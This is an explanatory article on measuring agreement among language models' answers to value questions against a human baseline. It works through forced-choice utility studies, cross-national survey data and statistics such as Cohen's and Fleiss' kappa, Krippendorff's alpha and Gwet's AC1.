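# Human agreement as the baseline for judging convergence among language models

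## Why does agreement between language models need a human baseline?

A language model is a computer program that learns to continue a passage of text by training on an enormous amount of writing. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build their chat assistants on such models. Researchers put questions about values to these assistants, for instance whether a certain lie is wrong or which of two events would be better. Models from different companies often give similar answers, and the usual name for this measured similarity is convergence. But people also answer many of these questions alike. A figure for convergence therefore needs a second figure beside it, the human baseline, which is the agreement found among people on the same items with the same measure. (An item is one question, statement or scenario.)

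### The convergence result in *Utility Engineering*

In February 2025, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues made one concrete claim of convergence in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, which they call outcomes. Some are trivial, such as receiving a kayak. In others, global poverty falls by 10%, an asteroid devastates the Earth, or Japan grants citizenship to a group of AIs. They showed 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world each model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. Newer models have since replaced all 23.

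The version for the NeurIPS conference contains the counts. Mazeika and colleagues collected 20 answers for each pair, ten in each order, and covered 8,965 of the 124,750 pairs that 500 outcomes make possible. They then turned the choices into numbers with a method that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Each outcome gets a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ², and the chance that the model picks outcome x over outcome y is

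P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. A fitting procedure looks for the values of μ and σ that best reproduce the recorded choices. The 500 means form one long list per model, its utility vector. To compare two models, Mazeika and colleagues took the cosine similarity of their vectors: multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both vectors. The result is 1 if the two lists are proportional, 0 if they have nothing to do with each other, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

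They sorted the models by their score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and found that similarity rises with the score. Weak models resemble one another little and strong ones a good deal. A second calculation points the same way. For each model and its four nearest neighbours in MMLU score, the spread of their utilities shrinks as the score goes up, with a correlation of −97.6%. (Neighbouring groups share most of their members, which smooths the curve, so that number probably flatters the trend.)

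Mazeika and colleagues report that they used no human subjects, so there is no human figure for the same 500 outcomes. They measure coherence against a random chooser. Utilities fitted to coin flips predict 50.3% of held-out choices, compared with 92.0% for GPT-4o. This shows that GPT-4o's choices are ordered, but not whether two people's preferences would agree more or less than two models' do. The closest the study comes to human data is a set of American politicians simulated by one model, Llama 3.3 70B. The simulated Bernie Sanders correlates at 0.98 with the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and at 0.13 with the simulated Donald Trump. These correlations reflect one model's impressions of famous allies and opponents, and Mazeika and colleagues regard their use of models as stand-ins for people as a proof of concept.

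The missing figure matters because most people would agree on many of the 500 outcomes. Nearly everyone would prefer the kayak to the asteroid. If two strangers ranked the whole list, their rankings would presumably have a fairly high cosine similarity, though exactly how high is unknown.

Language models may also become more similar with scale partly because their answers become more consistent. Weak models answer erratically, and two erratic sets of answers cannot match well even if the same ranking underlies both. The fitted utilities predict choices better as MMLU scores rise (a correlation of 75.6%), which fits this explanation. Mazeika and colleagues also note that the prompt sets no common starting point, so a model that assumes cancer has already been cured may assign little value to the news that it has been cured. They found that this caused little distortion, but suggest that a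 shared starting point would strengthen the convergence analysis in particular.

### How researchers elicit values from a model

The questionnaire, like forced choice, is one of three common methods. Researchers take a survey written for people, such as the World Values Survey or the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and have the model pick one of the printed answers. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reviews studies of this kind, many of which compute a distance between the model's answers and those of a population. This method is especially useful for a baseline because the human answers already exist. For example, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) uses World Values Survey respondents as a baseline and places them and the models in one space of ten basic values.

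Forced choices let a researcher ask about things that no survey covers, but there are then usually no human answers to compare with the results. The technique still works on newer models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted to seven models in four subject areas predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. A good fit may not mean that a model has a coherent set of values, however. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varied one value-relevant property of a statement in steps, with three versions on either side of the original, and found models less coherent across 100 such series than earlier work had suggested.

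The third method uses scenarios, which are short stories followed by a request for a verdict. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) gave 100 moral scenarios to five frontier models and found agreement of about 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That score would be high if people reached 0.4 on the same scenarios, but ordinary if they reached 0.8.

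With all three methods, one model can answer the same item differently when asked again. A model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. If "A" has a probability of 70%, about three calls in ten will return something else. Setting a parameter called temperature to zero makes the software always take the most likely piece, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services still return varying outputs. The order of the options can also change the answer. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever came first. In either order, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. The researchers interpret picking "A" in both orders as a sign of indifference, and average over the two orders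 to cancel the effect.

A model's self-agreement, the extent to which it repeats its own answers, can be surprisingly low. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026), models ranked the sentences of web documents by importance. On a scale where 0 is the overlap that sentence position and length alone would produce, two calls to GPT-4o agreed at 0.101, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, from rival companies, agreed at 0.203. A study that takes a single answer from each model will therefore count some random variation as disagreement between models.

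Two stages of training could make models alike. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of mostly human writing. In post-training, its developer turns it into a usable assistant by training it further on example answers and on ratings of its own answers.

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that pre-training causes the convergence, because developers draw on overlapping data. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) partly supports them. Training a model to keep to an answer format was enough for convergence to appear, and the study concludes that such training after pre-training can amplify convergence but cannot introduce it. Amplification would also fit *The One-Word Census* (2026), in which the most conformist of 105 models were heavily post-trained assistants from the major labs. These two studies used metaphors and one-word answers, so they bear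 on values only by analogy.

### Three kinds of agreement

Comparing models with people requires measuring agreement between two models, between two people, and between a model and a person. The simplest measure is pair agreement, the chance that two respondents drawn at random give the same answer to an item.

In an invented test item, a nurse promises to pass on a dying patient's letter to an estranged son. After the death, the family asks the nurse to destroy it. Should the nurse still deliver the letter? Of twenty models, nineteen answer yes and one answers no, so 171 of the 190 possible pairs of models agree, or 90%.

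Suppose 95 people in 100 would also say yes. Two people drawn at random would then agree with a probability of 0.95² + 0.05², or about 90%. Twenty people would agree about as much as the twenty models do, so the models' agreement would need no special explanation.

Now suppose that only 66 people in 100 would say yes. Pair agreement among people falls to 0.66² + 0.34², or about 55%, close to the 50% minimum for a two-answer item in a large population. Twenty passers-by would typically split about thirteen to seven, and at least nineteen would say yes in only about three of every thousand draws. Pair agreement among the models is still 90%, but now it needs an explanation. Real surveys contain both kinds of item.

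Agreement between models and people shows whether the models side with the human majority, which agreement among the models alone cannot show. If the nineteen models say yes, along with most people, a randomly chosen model and a randomly chosen person agree 64% of the time. If the nineteen say no while most people say yes, this drops to 36%. Agreement among the models is 90% in both cases.

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, give all three numbers for one set of 500 moral items:

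| Who agrees with whom | Agreement on the verdict |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.881 |
| Two frontier models | 0.912 |
| A frontier model and the human majority | 0.883 to 0.889 |

Agreement among Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 (0.912) is three percentage points higher than agreement among the human annotators (0.881). Without the human figure, 0.912 might look like evidence that the models are remarkably uniform. The human sample is small, with three annotators per item from a pool of five, and Machidon and colleagues deliberately chose short, clear items, which may have raised agreement among both humans and models. The last row compares a model with the annotators' majority verdict. When the annotators split two to one, a model that sides with the majority still disagrees with one of them, so its agreement with a single person is probably a little lower.

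### Two readings of a high figure

High agreement among models has two competing explanations. Models may be repeating what people already share. They learn from human writing, most of which assumes that cruelty is bad and promises matter, so they would agree with one another for the same reason that two people do. Or models may share a slant that people do not, produced by overlapping data or similar post-training, in which case they would agree even on items that divide people.

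Both readings have some support. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared how verdicts on moral dilemmas were spread among people and among models. Where people were nearly unanimous, the models matched them well, as the first reading predicts. Where people split almost evenly, the share of models' verdicts on a given side differed from the human share by about 0.3 even for a council of several models, and by 0.34 for GPT models.

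In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), models rated transcripts of school lessons, and their ratings correlated much more with one another than with those of trained experts. The study suggests that the models rely on a shared rule of thumb for good teaching. Interpreting this result still requires knowing how much the experts agree with one another, because no model can agree closely with two experts who rate the same lesson very differently.

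The readings also overlap more than they seem to. Suppose that every model gives the most common human answer to each item. On the nurse's letter, all of them say yes, so they agree 100% of the time, while people agree 55% of the time. Yes is also what most people say, but the models' answers leave out the third of the population that would say no. Something similar seems to happen in practice. On the most divided dilemmas in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, even the best models often gave a single verdict, usually "Acceptable". Distinguishing this from a slant of the models' own requires tests beyond the three numbers.

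One reading can also fit the verdicts while the other fits the reasons. Machidon and colleagues had people and models name the moral principles behind their judgments on everyday cases, such as harm, honesty or respect. They scored each pair of respondents by dividing the number of principles both named by the number at least one named. Pairs of people scored 0.420, pairs of frontier models 0.687, and models paired with people 0.350. On the verdicts, the same models had agreed with each other just three points more than people did.

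## How much do people agree with one another, within and across countries?

The idea that models agree because they repeat what people already share works only if people do share a good deal, and whether they do depends on what counts as agreement. If people rate their trust in science on a ten-point scale, two people who choose 7 and 10 give different answers, but both are on the trusting side. Two countries have the same spread of answers if the same share of people choose each point in both, even if people within each country disagree widely. Cross-national studies mostly compare groups, whereas studies of models mostly compare single answers, so their figures are not directly comparable.

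### From a split vote to a chance of agreement

Suppose a share p of a large population answers yes to an item and everyone else answers no. Draw two people at random. Both say yes with a probability of p × p, and both say no with a probability of (1 − p) × (1 − p). They cannot agree in any other way, so

pair agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

The two versions of the nurse's letter came out at 90% and 55% by this sum. Other splits give:

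| Split of the population | Pair agreement |
|---|---|
| 95 to 5 | 0.905 |
| 90 to 10 | 0.82 |
| 80 to 20 | 0.68 |
| 60 to 40 | 0.52 |
| 50 to 50 | 0.50 |

Pair agreement falls faster than most people would guess as a majority shrinks. Even when a population splits 80 to 20, two people drawn from it disagree almost one time in three. For two people to agree three times out of four, the split has to be about 85 to 15. Pair agreement changes little when the split is near 50 to 50, so it hardly distinguishes a modest majority from a tie.

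A study that scores models against the majority answer but people against one another uses two different measures of agreement. When answers split 80 to 20, a random respondent agrees with the majority 80% of the time but with a second random respondent only 68% of the time.

With more than two possible answers, the chance that two randomly chosen people agree is the sum of the squared shares, p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ². This is lowest when all k answers are equally popular, at 1/k, or 0.20 for five answers. For one person from each of two countries, the chance of agreement is p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₖqₖ, where p and q are the shares choosing each answer in the first and second country.

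Long scales produce low agreement figures even when opinion is not especially divided. The World Values Survey asks people to place themselves on a scale from 1 (left) to 10 (right). *A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) gives some of the counts from the survey's sixth round, which had 86,272 respondents in 60 countries. The most common answer was 5, chosen by 19,005 people, while 3,459 chose 1 and 5,354 chose 10. If everyone had answered and the rest were spread evenly over the other seven points, two random respondents would have picked the same point about 12% of the time. An uneven spread or skipped answers would raise this somewhat, but most of the gap between 12% and the figures in the table comes from the number of options.

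### Claims that somebody thought obvious

*A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, published in January 2024 by Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts of the University of Pennsylvania, tests agreement between people directly by measuring how widely they share common sense. Whiting and Watts gathered 4,407 short claims from news articles, political campaign emails, books of aphorisms, two collections of everyday knowledge built for AI research, and online participants who wrote claims on request. In *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, a set of seminar slides about the study, Liu (2024) points out that every claim was a candidate for common sense, because somebody had thought it self-evident or at least plausible enough to persuade others. People should therefore agree on these claims if they agree on any.

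Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) put the same claims to 35 language models, so their paper, *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, describes the human data in detail. Whiting and Watts recruited 2,046 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person rated 50 claims drawn at random, so each claim received about 23 ratings. For each claim, raters answered yes or no to whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most other people would.

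Each claim gets two scores from these answers. Consensus is the distance from an even split, stretched so that it runs from 0 to 1:

c = 2 × |p − 0.5|

where p is the share of raters who agree with the claim. Awareness is the share of raters who correctly predict which side the majority takes. The geometric mean of the two scores, √(consensus × awareness), is the claim's commonsensicality, which is high only if people agree and also know that they agree. For example, 19 of 22 raters agreed that "Experience is imperative to run a country", and 21 of the 22 expected most others to agree. Consensus is 0.73, awareness 0.95 and commonsensicality 0.83.

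Consensus converts directly into pair agreement. Substituting c into the formula above gives

pair agreement = (1 + c²) / 2

so two people would agree about experience in government roughly 76% of the time. They would agree 80% of the time that an accountant is good at mathematics and logic, which 89% of raters accepted. "Eighty percent of success is showing up" won over 12 of 21 raters, or 57%, and pair agreement on that one is about 51%, hardly better than a coin toss.

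The median claim has a commonsensicality of 70%. This score is not a rate of agreement, but we can estimate one from it. Awareness cannot exceed 1, so a claim with the median score must have a consensus of at least 0.49. Awareness is generally higher than consensus in these data, so consensus is unlikely to exceed 0.70. A consensus between 0.49 and 0.70 means that 75 to 85% of raters are on the majority side and that two raters agree 62 to 75% of the time. That is rather low for claims that somebody considered obvious. Nguyen and colleagues also note that many claims split raters almost evenly.

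Agreement depends on the kind of claim. Claims that raters classed as facts, such as that the Pope leads the Catholic Church, scored 9.4 points higher on commonsensicality than claims classed as opinions, such as "Never go on trips with anyone you do not love". Claims about the physical world scored higher than claims about society, and literal statements scored higher than figures of speech. According to Liu's summary of the results, claims about technology, natural science and geography scored high, while those about philosophy, social science and religion scored low. Answers to questions about values are mostly opinions about social life, so they belong with the claims that are less widely shared.

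These numbers are less exact than they look, for two reasons. First, all but ten of the people originally recruited lived in the United States, and in the final sample about 62% had a four-year degree or more and 58% called themselves liberal on social questions. A representative sample of Americans might well agree less, and a representative sample of the world even less. Second, each claim received few ratings. When Nguyen and colleagues split the raters at random into two halves and scored every claim in each half, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.60. They read this as evidence of how varied human common sense is, but some of the difference between the halves must be sampling error, because each half contributes only eleven or twelve ratings to a typical claim.

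### Agreeing on many claims at once

Whiting and Watts also measured how many claims a whole group shares, which produced their most quoted result. They looked for a fraction of the population that gave identical responses to a fraction of the claims, and called the trade-off between the two fractions pq common sense. Each response includes both the rater's own view and the rater's guess about other people's, so each claim has four possible responses.

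No rater saw more than 50 of the 4,407 claims, so Whiting and Watts trained a statistical model on the 102,300 ratings they had and used it to predict the other nine million or so. They then searched the network of people and claims for cliques, which are groups of people who all agree on a set of claims. According to their laboratory, CSSLab, most cliques contain few people or few claims. Liu reports that in a sample of 50 claims, chosen to range from obvious to disputed, the largest group that shared a quarter of the claims included about 8% of the people, and practically nobody shared half. These figures are probably too high, since the model tended to overstate agreement. Whiting told Penn Today that each person's idea of common sense "may be uniquely their own".

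That conclusion is compatible with two people agreeing on most claims. Agreement on a whole set of claims shrinks with every claim added, even when each claim has a solid majority behind it. Suppose that every claim splits 80 to 20 and that people's answers to different claims are independent. Two people would then agree on 68% of the claims on average, but only about 7% of the population (0.8¹²) would side with the majority on all of twelve given claims, and only 0.4% on all of twenty-five. Twelve and twenty-five are about a quarter and a half of a sample of 50, so this simple model comes close to the published decline. The real search differs in two ways. It picks the most favourable claims, which enlarges the groups, and it requires people's guesses about others to match too, which shrinks them.

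Twenty models may also agree pairwise on 90% of items but all give the same answer on far fewer. A pq figure for people is therefore a fair baseline only for a pq figure for models.

Whiting and Watts found that age, education and political leaning made little difference to a person's commonsensicality, but people with more social perceptiveness (skill at reading others' thoughts and feelings) tended to score higher. So the disagreement in their data does not come mainly from one kind of person having common sense and another lacking it.

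### When two countries overlap

Hanel and colleagues found much more agreement, largely because they compared groups. They used 22 variables from the World Values Survey. Ten are single items on basic values, in which respondents say how much they resemble a described person, such as one who wants to be rich. The others include trust in strangers, trust in science, left-right position, and moral attitudes to sexual behaviour, dishonesty and violence in the family. For each variable, they compared all 1,770 pairs of the 60 countries, as well as groups defined by gender, age, education, income and religion.

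Their main measure is the percentage of common responses. Draw the answers of both groups as bell curves over the same scale, and the measure is the area that the curves share. It depends on only one quantity, d, the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation:

percentage of common responses = 100 × 2Φ(−|d| / 2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution that also appears in Thurstone's method. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.8 large, yet the curves still share 69% of their area. At 0.5 they share 80% and at 0.2 they share 92%.

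Hanel and colleagues add a second measure, because overlap takes no account of where on the scale the groups stand. The absolute effect is the difference between the two medians as a percentage of the greatest difference that the scale allows:

absolute effect = 100 × (median A − median B) / (scale maximum − scale minimum)

They call two groups more similar than different if the common responses exceed 50% and the absolute effect is under 50%.

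Across all six ways of grouping people, the average overlap was 93%. Countries were the least alike, with an average overlap of 84% and an average absolute effect of 14%. Only 274 of 41,821 comparisons showed more difference than similarity on both measures, and all 274 were between countries. The 93% average is of little use as a baseline for cultures because five of the six groupings are not by country. Men and women in this survey, for example, come from the same 60 countries, so both groups include the range of opinion across those countries and would overlap heavily unless sex strongly shaped people's answers.

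Trust in science shows how the measures work. Americans and Yemenis share 80% of their responses, even though Yemenis trust science more by half a standard deviation, a highly significant difference. India and Libya share the least, 42%, with means of 6.05 and 8.92 on the ten-point scale. But the typical respondent in each of the 60 countries scores above the midpoint, and Hanel and colleagues conclude that people in all of them have high trust in science.

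The finding that all nations lean towards trust describes national averages, and is less true of individuals. Indian answers have a standard deviation of 2.10. If they follow a bell curve, about 40% of Indians fall below the midpoint of 5.5, and two Indians chosen at random are on the same side of it only about 52% of the time. Two Libyans are probably on the same side more than nine times out of ten, yet both countries count equally towards the finding.

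Overlap is lowest on moral questions, falling to 6% on attitudes to abortion, homosexuality and similar matters, with an absolute effect of 67%. Pakistani respondents found such behaviour least justifiable, with a median of 1.14 out of 10, and Dutch and Swedish respondents found it most justifiable, with medians of 7.14. Their views are opposed, at different ends of the scale. On violence in the family, Rwanda and Sweden share only 28% of their responses, but the average Rwandan answer, 4.50, is still on the unjustifiable side of the scale.

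People in many countries largely agree on this moral subject. In 28 countries, including Sweden, condemnation is so strong that the median answer is the lowest possible and the mean is below 2. At most 22% of respondents in each of these countries can therefore be above the midpoint, so two people from the same country must be on the same side at least 65% of the time, and the true figure is very likely much higher.

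### Why overlap is not agreement

Suppose that two countries each split 50 to 50 on a yes/no item. Their answers are distributed identically, so the overlap is 100%. But a person from one country agrees with a person from the other only half the time, and compatriots do no better. For a yes/no item, the overlap is 100% minus the difference between the two countries' shares of yes answers, and it can be combined with very different rates of agreement:

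| Yes in country A | Yes in country B | Overlap | One person from each agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | 80% | 48% |
| 95% | 75% | 80% | 72.5% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The countries in the last row overlap least, yet their citizens agree far more often than those in the first row.

On longer scales, disagreement within countries raises the overlap between them, because the measure divides the gap between the means by the spread of answers. Suppose two countries have means one point apart on a long scale. If answers in each country have a standard deviation of 2.5, the countries overlap by 84%, the average that Hanel and colleagues report for countries. If the standard deviation is 0.5, they overlap by only 32%. Yet individual people are further apart in the pair with the higher overlap. Two people drawn at random, one from each country, would be within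 a point of each other only about a fifth of the time in the more divided countries, compared with half the time in the less divided ones.

Hanel and colleagues wanted to correct the impression, left by decades of research on differences, that groups are very different. They were not trying to measure agreement between individual people. Overlap suits their purpose, and it would also be the right baseline for comparing the spread of answers from two families of models, each sampled many times. For comparing single answers from single models, it sets the human figure far too high.

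### How alike nations rank their values

Researchers often give a model a values questionnaire and correlate the resulting profile with another model's. The closest human counterpart at the level of countries is *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001). Respondents rated 56 or 57 values, such as honesty or wealth, as guiding principles in their own lives, on a scale from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Schwartz and Bardi averaged 45 of these ratings into ten types of value and corrected for national differences in how people used the scale, which gave each national sample a profile of ten numbers. They then correlated each profile with the average profile of the other nations, so that no nation's own data could inflate its score.

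| Samples | Nations | Mean correlation with the average of the other nations |
|---|---|---|
| Representative or nearly so | 13 | 0.92 |
| School teachers | 56 | 0.90 |
| College students | 54 | 0.91 |
| African nations among the teachers | 5 | 0.80 |
| African nations among the students | 6 | 0.73 |

Among the 13 representative samples, Chile had the lowest correlation at 0.80, and white South Africans the highest at 0.97. Nearly everywhere, people put benevolence (care for those close to them) at or near the top, followed by self-direction (independent thought and action) and universalism (concern for all people), with power last. People in the black African samples put conformity first and self-direction unusually low, and these samples agreed closely with one another, at 0.92 for teachers and 0.94 for students. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that large, hierarchical households make conformity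 more necessary there. They also concede that the abstract questionnaire gave unreliable data in six samples, most of them African, which probably explains part of the difference from other countries.

So a correlation of 0.9 between value profiles is normal for humans, at least when comparing whole nations. The table compares each nation with an average of dozens of nations, which is smoother than any single nation, so its correlations are higher than those between two nations. If nations depart from the common pattern independently of one another, the correlation between two of them is roughly the square of the figure in the table, or about 0.81 to 0.85. This lower range is the appropriate baseline when two models are compared directly with each other.

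The step down to individual people is much larger. Averaging removes personal differences and keeps what is common, even if there is little in common. If r is the correlation between two people's profiles, the correlation between the averages of two groups of n people from the same population is

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With n = 200, about the size of many of these samples, a correlation of only 0.05 between individuals is enough to produce a correlation of 0.91 between groups. The correlation between individuals is no doubt higher than 0.05, because real national differences lower the group correlation, but we cannot tell how much higher from the national correlations alone.

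High correlations can also hide differences that matter. Teachers' and students' average profiles correlate at 0.93, but the two groups differ significantly on eight of the ten values, with teachers giving more weight to security, tradition and conformity. American students, like nearly everyone, put benevolence first, but they rate universalism 1.7 standard deviations below the international norm and achievement 1.7 above it. Schwartz and Bardi use these examples to warn against interpreting any group's ranking without comparing it with the international average.

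### Most disagreement is between compatriots

Statisticians divide the variance in people's answers into variance between countries, which reflects how far apart the national averages are, and variance within countries, which reflects how far apart compatriots are. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities*, did this for three large data sets, which used different questionnaires and covered 67, 19 and 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries, with particularly wide agreement that values of autonomy, relatedness and competence are important. Only conformity values fit the idea that each culture has its own shared system of values.

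*Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) cites that work as showing that a person's country explains on average only 2 to 12% of the variance between individuals. The overlap study points to a similar figure, since its average difference between two countries, 0.39 standard deviations, would mean that roughly a tenth of the variance is between countries.

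Country explains 2 to 12% of the variance in basic values, so the other 88 to 98% is among people who live in the same country. Even at 12%, the typical difference between two compatriots is only about 6% smaller than between two people from anywhere in the sample. At 2%, it is about 1% smaller. A small country share could occur with near-unanimity or bitter division, because it only compares differences between countries with differences within them. It does rule out, at least for basic values, the idea that people agree within countries and disagree mainly across them.

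Pairs of people within one country disagree about the importance of basic values nearly as much as pairs from a worldwide sample, so a sample from one country can serve as the baseline. The moral items on sex and family are the exception, because disagreement on them depends a great deal on the country.

Such figures can also go out of date. *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), a study of 40 World Values Survey items in 76 countries, measures differences between national averages separately from differences of opinion within each country. It finds that the national averages have moved apart over time. Schwartz and Bardi's 2001 baseline may therefore overstate how close countries are today, although their questionnaire covers more abstract values than most of the survey items do.

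Some of the agreement probably arises because the values are abstract, since people can rate a value alike and still connect it with different behaviour. Earlier research summarised in the study of value instantiation found that Turks value equality as much as other Europeans do but support equality between men and women less strongly. The two attitudes were slightly negatively related in Turkey but positively related in most other European countries. The study itself asked students in Brazil and India, and students and staff in Britain, to describe situations in which a given value matters. Their answers differed in several ways between countries and varied a great deal within each. In a second experiment, participants could usually match examples from another country to the right value, so they understood the values in much the same way even though they first thought of different cases.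 People will thus agree more about whether equality matters than about who should get a particular job.

The premise that people already agree on most survey items therefore holds for groups and for general principles, but not for exact answers from two random people. National averages rank the basic values in much the same order, and on many items most countries lean the same way. Even on a typical claim that somebody considered common sense, two Americans agree perhaps 62 to 75% of the time, and exact matches are much rarer on items with long scales.

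People agree more on the short, clear cases that Machidon and colleagues chose, where agreement of 0.881 corresponds to about 94 people in 100 giving the same answer. Shared human values could therefore explain 90% agreement among models on a yes/no survey only if about 95% of people gave the same answer to its items, which has to be checked item by item.

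## Which measure of agreement should be used?

Researchers who check items one by one still have to choose how to turn the answers into a single number. They use at least half a dozen measures, and the same answers can score 0.9 on one and 0 on another.

### Raw agreement

Raw percentage agreement is pair agreement counted from data. If n respondents answer an item, n₁ of them choosing one option, n₂ another and so on, then

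raw agreement = [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] / [n(n − 1)]

and the study averages this over its items. The result is easy to understand, but its lowest possible value is not zero. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, work out the minimum for yes/no questions. Among three respondents, two must always give the same answer, so agreement cannot fall below 33%. Among twenty, the minimum is 47%.

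Adding questions that nobody disputes also raises raw agreement. Menzner and Leidner illustrate this with the drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit. People asked to tick the animals they see may disagree about the duck and the rabbit, but they all leave the other boxes empty, so each irrelevant animal on the list raises their agreement. An easy choice, such as one between a kayak and an asteroid, has the same effect.

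### Kappa depends on the mix of items

Cohen's kappa, for two respondents, and Fleiss' kappa, for larger groups, subtract the agreement that the overall frequencies of the answers would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Cohen's kappa calculates expected agreement from each respondent's own answer frequencies, while Fleiss' kappa uses the pooled frequencies of all respondents. If a share p of the pooled answers are yes, Fleiss' expected agreement is p² + (1 − p)². A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no higher than expected.

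Suppose set A consists of 100 yes/no items. On half of them, 95% of people say yes, and on the other half, 5% do. In set B, 95% say yes to every item. Every item in both sets splits people 95 to 5, so pair agreement is 0.905 in both. But half of all the answers in set A are yes, so expected agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.905 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.81. In set B, 95% of all answers are yes, so expected agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 and kappa is 0.

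Reversing half of the statements in set B, so that "It is wrong to torture animals for fun" becomes "It is fine to torture animals for fun", turns it into set A. This raises kappa from 0 to 0.81, even though nobody has changed their mind.

This happens because kappa measures how much the answer depends on the item. For yes/no items and a large population, it equals the variance of the yes-shares across items, divided by p(1 − p). In set B the yes-shares do not vary, so kappa is 0. Measuring dependence on the item makes kappa useful for checking diagnoses. Two doctors who each diagnose flu in a random 95% of their patients will agree on about 90% of them without being able to tell who is ill, and kappa will be about 0. In a questionnaire about values, however, near-unanimity on every item is real agreement, and the measure should not depend on which way round the statements are worded.

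Statisticians disagree about whether this is a fault in kappa. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023), Gwet objects that the formula estimates chance agreement from all the answers, as if people had given them all at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to achieve with any measure when the cases are very similar.

Two alternatives keep kappa's formula but change the expected agreement. For yes/no items, PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa) fixes expected agreement at 0.5, and Gwet's AC1 sets it at 2p(1 − p), which shrinks as one answer becomes dominant.

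| Measure | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair agreement | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.81 | 0 |
| PABAK | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| AC1 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

For yes/no items, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, so it adds no information. AC1 can be high even if everyone answers at random with the same strong lean towards yes. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main measure before seeing the results and reporting raw agreement alongside it.

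Gaps this wide also occur in real data. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters gave 13 of 14 models the same score on one attribute, and kappa was 0.00.

Language models show a milder version of this. In *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics*, Smith, Ho and Laux (2026) had five models from 2024 and 2025 judge whether a song's narrator had high self-esteem, had high self-control, sought to belong and sought recognition. They report both raw agreement and kappa on 38,394 songs for two of the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini. The expected agreement in the last column follows from those two figures.

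| Judgment | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-esteem | 92.3% | 0.816 | 58% |
| Self-control | 91.0% | 0.752 | 64% |
| Seeking recognition | 90.9% | 0.512 | 81% |
| Seeking belonging | 80.3% | 0.337 | 70% |

The two models agree equally often about self-control and recognition, but kappa is much lower for recognition, where one answer is more common. They agree about belonging on 80% of songs, only ten percentage points more than expected by chance, given how often each model gives each answer. These figures compare each model's most frequent label over repeated runs, which removes some random variation. Among all five models, with one run each, Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.42 for recognition to 0.61 for self-esteem.

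Kappa can differ between people and models even when both groups answer the same items and agree among themselves equally often. Suppose raw agreement is 80% in each group, but people say yes half the time and models say yes 80% of the time. Kappa is then 0.60 for people and 0.375 for models.

### Alpha for ordered answers

On a ten-point scale, ordinary kappa counts 7 against 8 as a complete disagreement, just like 1 against 10. Krippendorff's alpha can give partial credit:

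alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is the average distance between two answers to the same item. Expected disagreement is the average distance between two answers from the whole pool, whichever items they belong to. The researcher chooses how to measure distance. If all different answers are treated as equally far apart, alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa. For numerical scales, a common choice is the squared difference in points. The ordinal version uses the number of answers in the pool that lie between the two.

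The choice of measure can make a large difference. Suppose answers are spread evenly over a five-point scale, and two respondents match on half the items and are one point apart on the rest. Kappa counts only exact matches, so it is (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.375. Alpha here uses squared distance, which averages 0.5 between the two answers to an item and 4 between answers drawn at random from the pool, so it is 1 − 0.5/4 = 0.875. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people scored a chatbot's answers from 0 to 2 for correctness. They were unanimous on only 55.8% of the answers, but their disagreements were often between 1 and 2, and ordinal alpha was 0.687, higher than Fleiss' kappa.

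Alpha depends on the mix of items in the same way as kappa. It also doesn't account for which side of the midpoint an answer is on. With squared distances, a disagreement between 7 and 10 counts nine times as much as one between 5 and 6, even though 7 and 10 are on the same side of the midpoint and 5 and 6 are on opposite sides.

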